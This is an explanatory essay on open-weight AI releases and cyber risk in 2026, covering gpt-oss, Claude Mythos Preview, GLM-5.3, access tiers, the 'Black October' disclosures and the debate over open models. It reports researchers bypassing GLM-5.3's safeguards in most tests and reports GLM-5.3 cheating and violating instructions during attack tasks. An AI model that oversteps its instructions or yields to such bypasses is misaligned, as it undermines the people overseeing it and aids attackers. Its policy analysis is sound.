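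The researchers did try other methods, but none added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is more convincing. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Even so, on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss.

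But small additions can accumulate over a series of releases, as OpenAI warned. Open models improved quickly over the following year. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recounts Anthropic's report that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. In Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI independently observed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

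The restriction did not depend on the model crossing a numerical threshold. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. It therefore gave trusted cyber defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's users have installed a fix.

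Refusal training would have been a poor substitute for choosing who could use the model. A company may ask for a working attack to find out whether a flaw in its own software is serious, and a criminal would ask for the same thing. A model that refused both requests would be much less useful for the work Anthropic wanted done.

The head start was short. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep the capability away from malicious users. Axios (2026) reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's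 safeguards.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities, and it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models on a test of building attacks. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

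Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also published an assessment that ranked the model highly among open ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks and also violated instructions. As with the Claude incidents, a model that oversteps its instructions may still be good enough for an attacker who cares only about the goal.

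### Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained why it had published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The company tested the model's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, its ability to put that knowledge to use, and its handling of ordinary harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and cyberattacks and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage. The company then fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities. In its own tests, both models performed in line with other open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

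Thinking Machines Lab also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or how easily people could customise it, might make an existing harmful capability much easier to use. Like the add-on files for Stable Diffusion, this is a matter of control, which a comparison of capability scores would not measure.

Whether a model passes this kind of test depends on when it comes out. GLM-5.3's weights became public a few weeks later and raised the cyber risk from existing open models. A developer could then have released a much more dangerous model than Inkling and still have found no material added risk. Thinking Machines Lab partly addresses this with its second requirement, that the surrounding "ecosystem" be ready, which means, for example, that organisations can fix their systems early and catch attacks in progress. If defences haven't kept up with the open models already available,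 the existence of those models is a poor reason to release another.

Thinking Machines Lab also wants to know whether developers can remove dangerous capabilities without reducing general intelligence, which it calls an active research question. It is mainly interested in capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge. If developers can remove them, they could publish a capable model and let anyone steer it, because the model would lack the dangerous capabilities.

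The evidence on filtering is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering removed knowledge about biological threats from small models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous documents and roughly halved several other sets of biology texts. It found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose biology texts had not been halved. The two results don't conflict, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of the dangerous texts.

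Cybersecurity ability is probably harder to separate from programming ability, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing the program. Developers can still decide not to train a model specifically on attacks. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 this way, but nobody knows how much of the model's ability came from that training and how much it would have had anyway from its programming skill.

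### Access tiers

If developers can't separate a dangerous capability from a useful one, they can decide who gets to use it. Access tiers give different users different amounts of control over the same model. For Opus 4, Anthropic could exempt organisations from some of the classifiers after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. It kept monitoring them, and could switch the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software.

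In P = C × S, a vetted user gets a higher S on sensitive tasks than everyone else. The model still can't tell a defender from an attacker, but the company has checked the user beforehand, which supplies the information that Mattsson and colleagues' proof showed to be missing.

Vetting lets in some malicious applicants and turns away some honest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people want full access to a model and 100 of them are malicious. The company rejects 95% of the malicious applicants, but also 10% of the honest ones, perhaps because they are volunteers and no organisation supports them.

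| | Honest users with full access | Malicious users with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | 8,910 | 5 |
| Published weights | 9,900 | 100 |

In this invented example, vetting keeps out 95 malicious users and 990 honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each malicious user could do and how much good the excluded honest users would have done. If someone else publishes an equally capable model, the 95 can use that instead, and vetting no longer protects anyone from them. A vetted tier is therefore most useful while a company is well ahead of the best open model.

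The company can also reverse a release decision, or a government can make it do so. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

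Z.ai had access tiers for GLM-5.3, but they ended when it published the weights. After that, it could not monitor private copies, cut off a malicious user or require anyone to install a safer version. A company can restrict access first and publish the weights later if the risk turns out to be low, but it can't undo publication. This is a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, though waiting also delays any benefits from the model.

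### The October 2026 disclosures

Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, security teams disclosed an unusual number of serious flaws in widely used software. The best known were two in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Nicknamed PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker run their own code on a web server. PHP's security team rated their severity 9.2 out of 10.

The teams had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October. Two days before, someone revealed the flaws' existence and the planned date on an internet forum, and PHP brought its fix forward to the 21st, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The post did not explain how the flaws worked, but Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) reports that attackers were using them by the time the fix came out. The PHP Foundation blamed one security company for leaking a video of an attack and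 another for publishing fixes six hours early.

Many servers could not get an official fix. One count on 20 October found that about 884,000 servers, 59% of those that reported a PHP version, reported one that no longer received security updates. Nobody had yet confirmed that those versions were vulnerable.

GitLab, a platform where organisations store and manage code, fixed two maximum-severity flaws that month. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the second affected versions going back 12 years. An attacker soon tried to exploit GitLab on a server belonging to Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The project had updated GitLab, but The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) explains that the update alone did not fix a flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs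 on.

People began to call the month "Black October". The publication of GLM-5.3 does not fully explain it, because the people who found the PHP flaws used closed models. According to Silcock, one team, from the security company Calif, used GPT-5.6 Sol as part of an OpenAI programme to fix software. The other, from Google's security company Wiz, used Gemini 4 Argon. Both were trying to get the flaws fixed.

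Human auditors had found one of the two flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers set it aside because nobody could work out how to turn it into an attack. The models worked out an attack, which takes more skill than noticing a weakness and is therefore evidence of greater capability. Some critics argue, however, that the PHP attacks depended on unrealistic assumptions about the servers.

Nobody has publicly established which models, if any, the October attackers used. Someone who runs an open model privately leaves no record with an AI company, so a lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. But an open model could have done similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on the browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish each security fix in their code before users receive the update,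 so attackers can study the fix and attack people who don't have it yet.

GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have stolen files from the computer of anyone who simply opened a certain web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each version and needed 12 in the fastest case. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the project spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of building a test environment. Spending about the same on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack.

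The researchers told the model that it was taking part in a security exercise, and it never refused, so ordinary authorised control was enough and they did not need to remove any safeguards. The difference in results between Firefox and Chrome came from the model's capability and the strength of each browser's defences. To attack the newest versions, the model also had to combine the recent fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

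The experiment also complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. When defenders use a restricted model such as Mythos Preview to find a flaw in open-source software, they normally publish a fix, and an attacker with an open model can use that fix to locate the flaw. A head start therefore works best if users receive the fix almost as soon as it becomes public. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship.

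### The debate over open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in April that fears about an open model like Mythos were misguided. Early in October he went further and suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, with little public evidence of a change. Lambert expected such a model to lead to more cyberattacks, but only by accelerating an existing trend. Others had been much more alarmed, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

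After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" undersold the turbulence for anyone who had not expected it, and gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a new era of instability in measured terms. But he thought that although technology companies were having to work much harder, public infrastructure had not failed so far. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, someone must still get people to visit the malicious page.

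The October events don't resolve a weakness in his original argument. GLM-5.3 became public after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If that work prevented serious harm, the relative calm of September doesn't show that publishing Mythos in April would have been safe. A month is also a short time to judge by, since attackers need to learn how to use a new model and victims may not notice a break-in for a while. But the October disclosures are poor evidence against open models in particular, because they would probably have happened even if GLM-5.3 had stayed private.

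Other writers worried more about what ordinary criminals could do with a private model than about the discovery of new flaws. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that most cybercrime has no single bottleneck, and that an open model without guardrails could help with many tasks at once. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that the safeguards AI companies propose generally assume attackers don't have the weights, although open models have trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months.

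Supporters of openness reply that safeguards can get in defenders' way. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes a 2026 incident in which people using a closed model accidentally set off a serious cyberattack. Guardrails then prevented other closed models from helping the defenders, who got help from an open model instead. Defenders who depend on a closed model can do only the work its developer permits, and some closed models allow more than others. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's model to find a serious flaw in WordPress, the website software, for about $25, and notes that the model allowed a wider range of security work than Claude Fable 5.

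Open weights also benefit researchers. Thinking Machines Lab argues that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others inspect and revise them. Much of the research on how safeguards fail, including work on fine-tuning and Hoscilowicz's comparison of tuned and untuned models, used open models because outsiders can alter and retest them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also says openness lets small teams build on advanced models they could not afford to train.

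Open models also make their users less dependent on a few companies. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that having many models may reduce the concentration of power and the risk that everyone adopts one way of thinking. It also acknowledges that some supporters have commercial motives. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that models run on, so it gains if many organisations train and run them. That is a reason to examine Nvidia's arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

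Restricted access could in principle serve many defenders and researchers, if companies vetted them quickly and let them study a model's internals. But it can't make them independent, because the company, or a government with power over it, can always withdraw access. Customers who relied on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 lost them in June 2026 through no fault of their own. People who run an open model on their own computers can't be cut off this way, and that includes criminals with a copy of GLM-5.3.
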